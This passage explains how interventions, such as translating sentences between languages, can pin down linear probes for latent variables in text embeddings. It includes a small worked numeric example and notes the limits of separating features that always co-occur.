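Interventions can remove the linear ambiguity even if the latent variables are correlated in ordinary text. If we change one latent variable and hold the others fixed, the embedding moves along that variable's column of A. For example, translating English sentences into French reveals the displacement for language, as long as the translation does not also change the tone or the level of detail. Nelson and colleagues contrast their unsupervised method with causal representation learning, a field that uses interventions as supervision.

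One intervention does not determine the probe, though, because a probe for language must also ignore every other variable. In the example, changing the first variable by 1 moves the embedding by (2, 0), and any probe of the form (0.5, t) gives this displacement a score of 1. To find t, we also need to know that changing the second variable moves the embedding by (1, 1). The probe must give that displacement a score of 0, so t must be −0.5.

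A corpus that contains every text in both languages would also make language independent of topic, which would remove one source of error for ICA. Similarly, Peng and colleagues note that two features cannot be separated if they always occur together, so texts that contain one without the other are especially useful. Such texts don't always exist. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so more text cannot determine how much of the "animal" vector belongs in the "dog" vector unless someone also specifies how strongly "animal" should be active when the text is about dogs.
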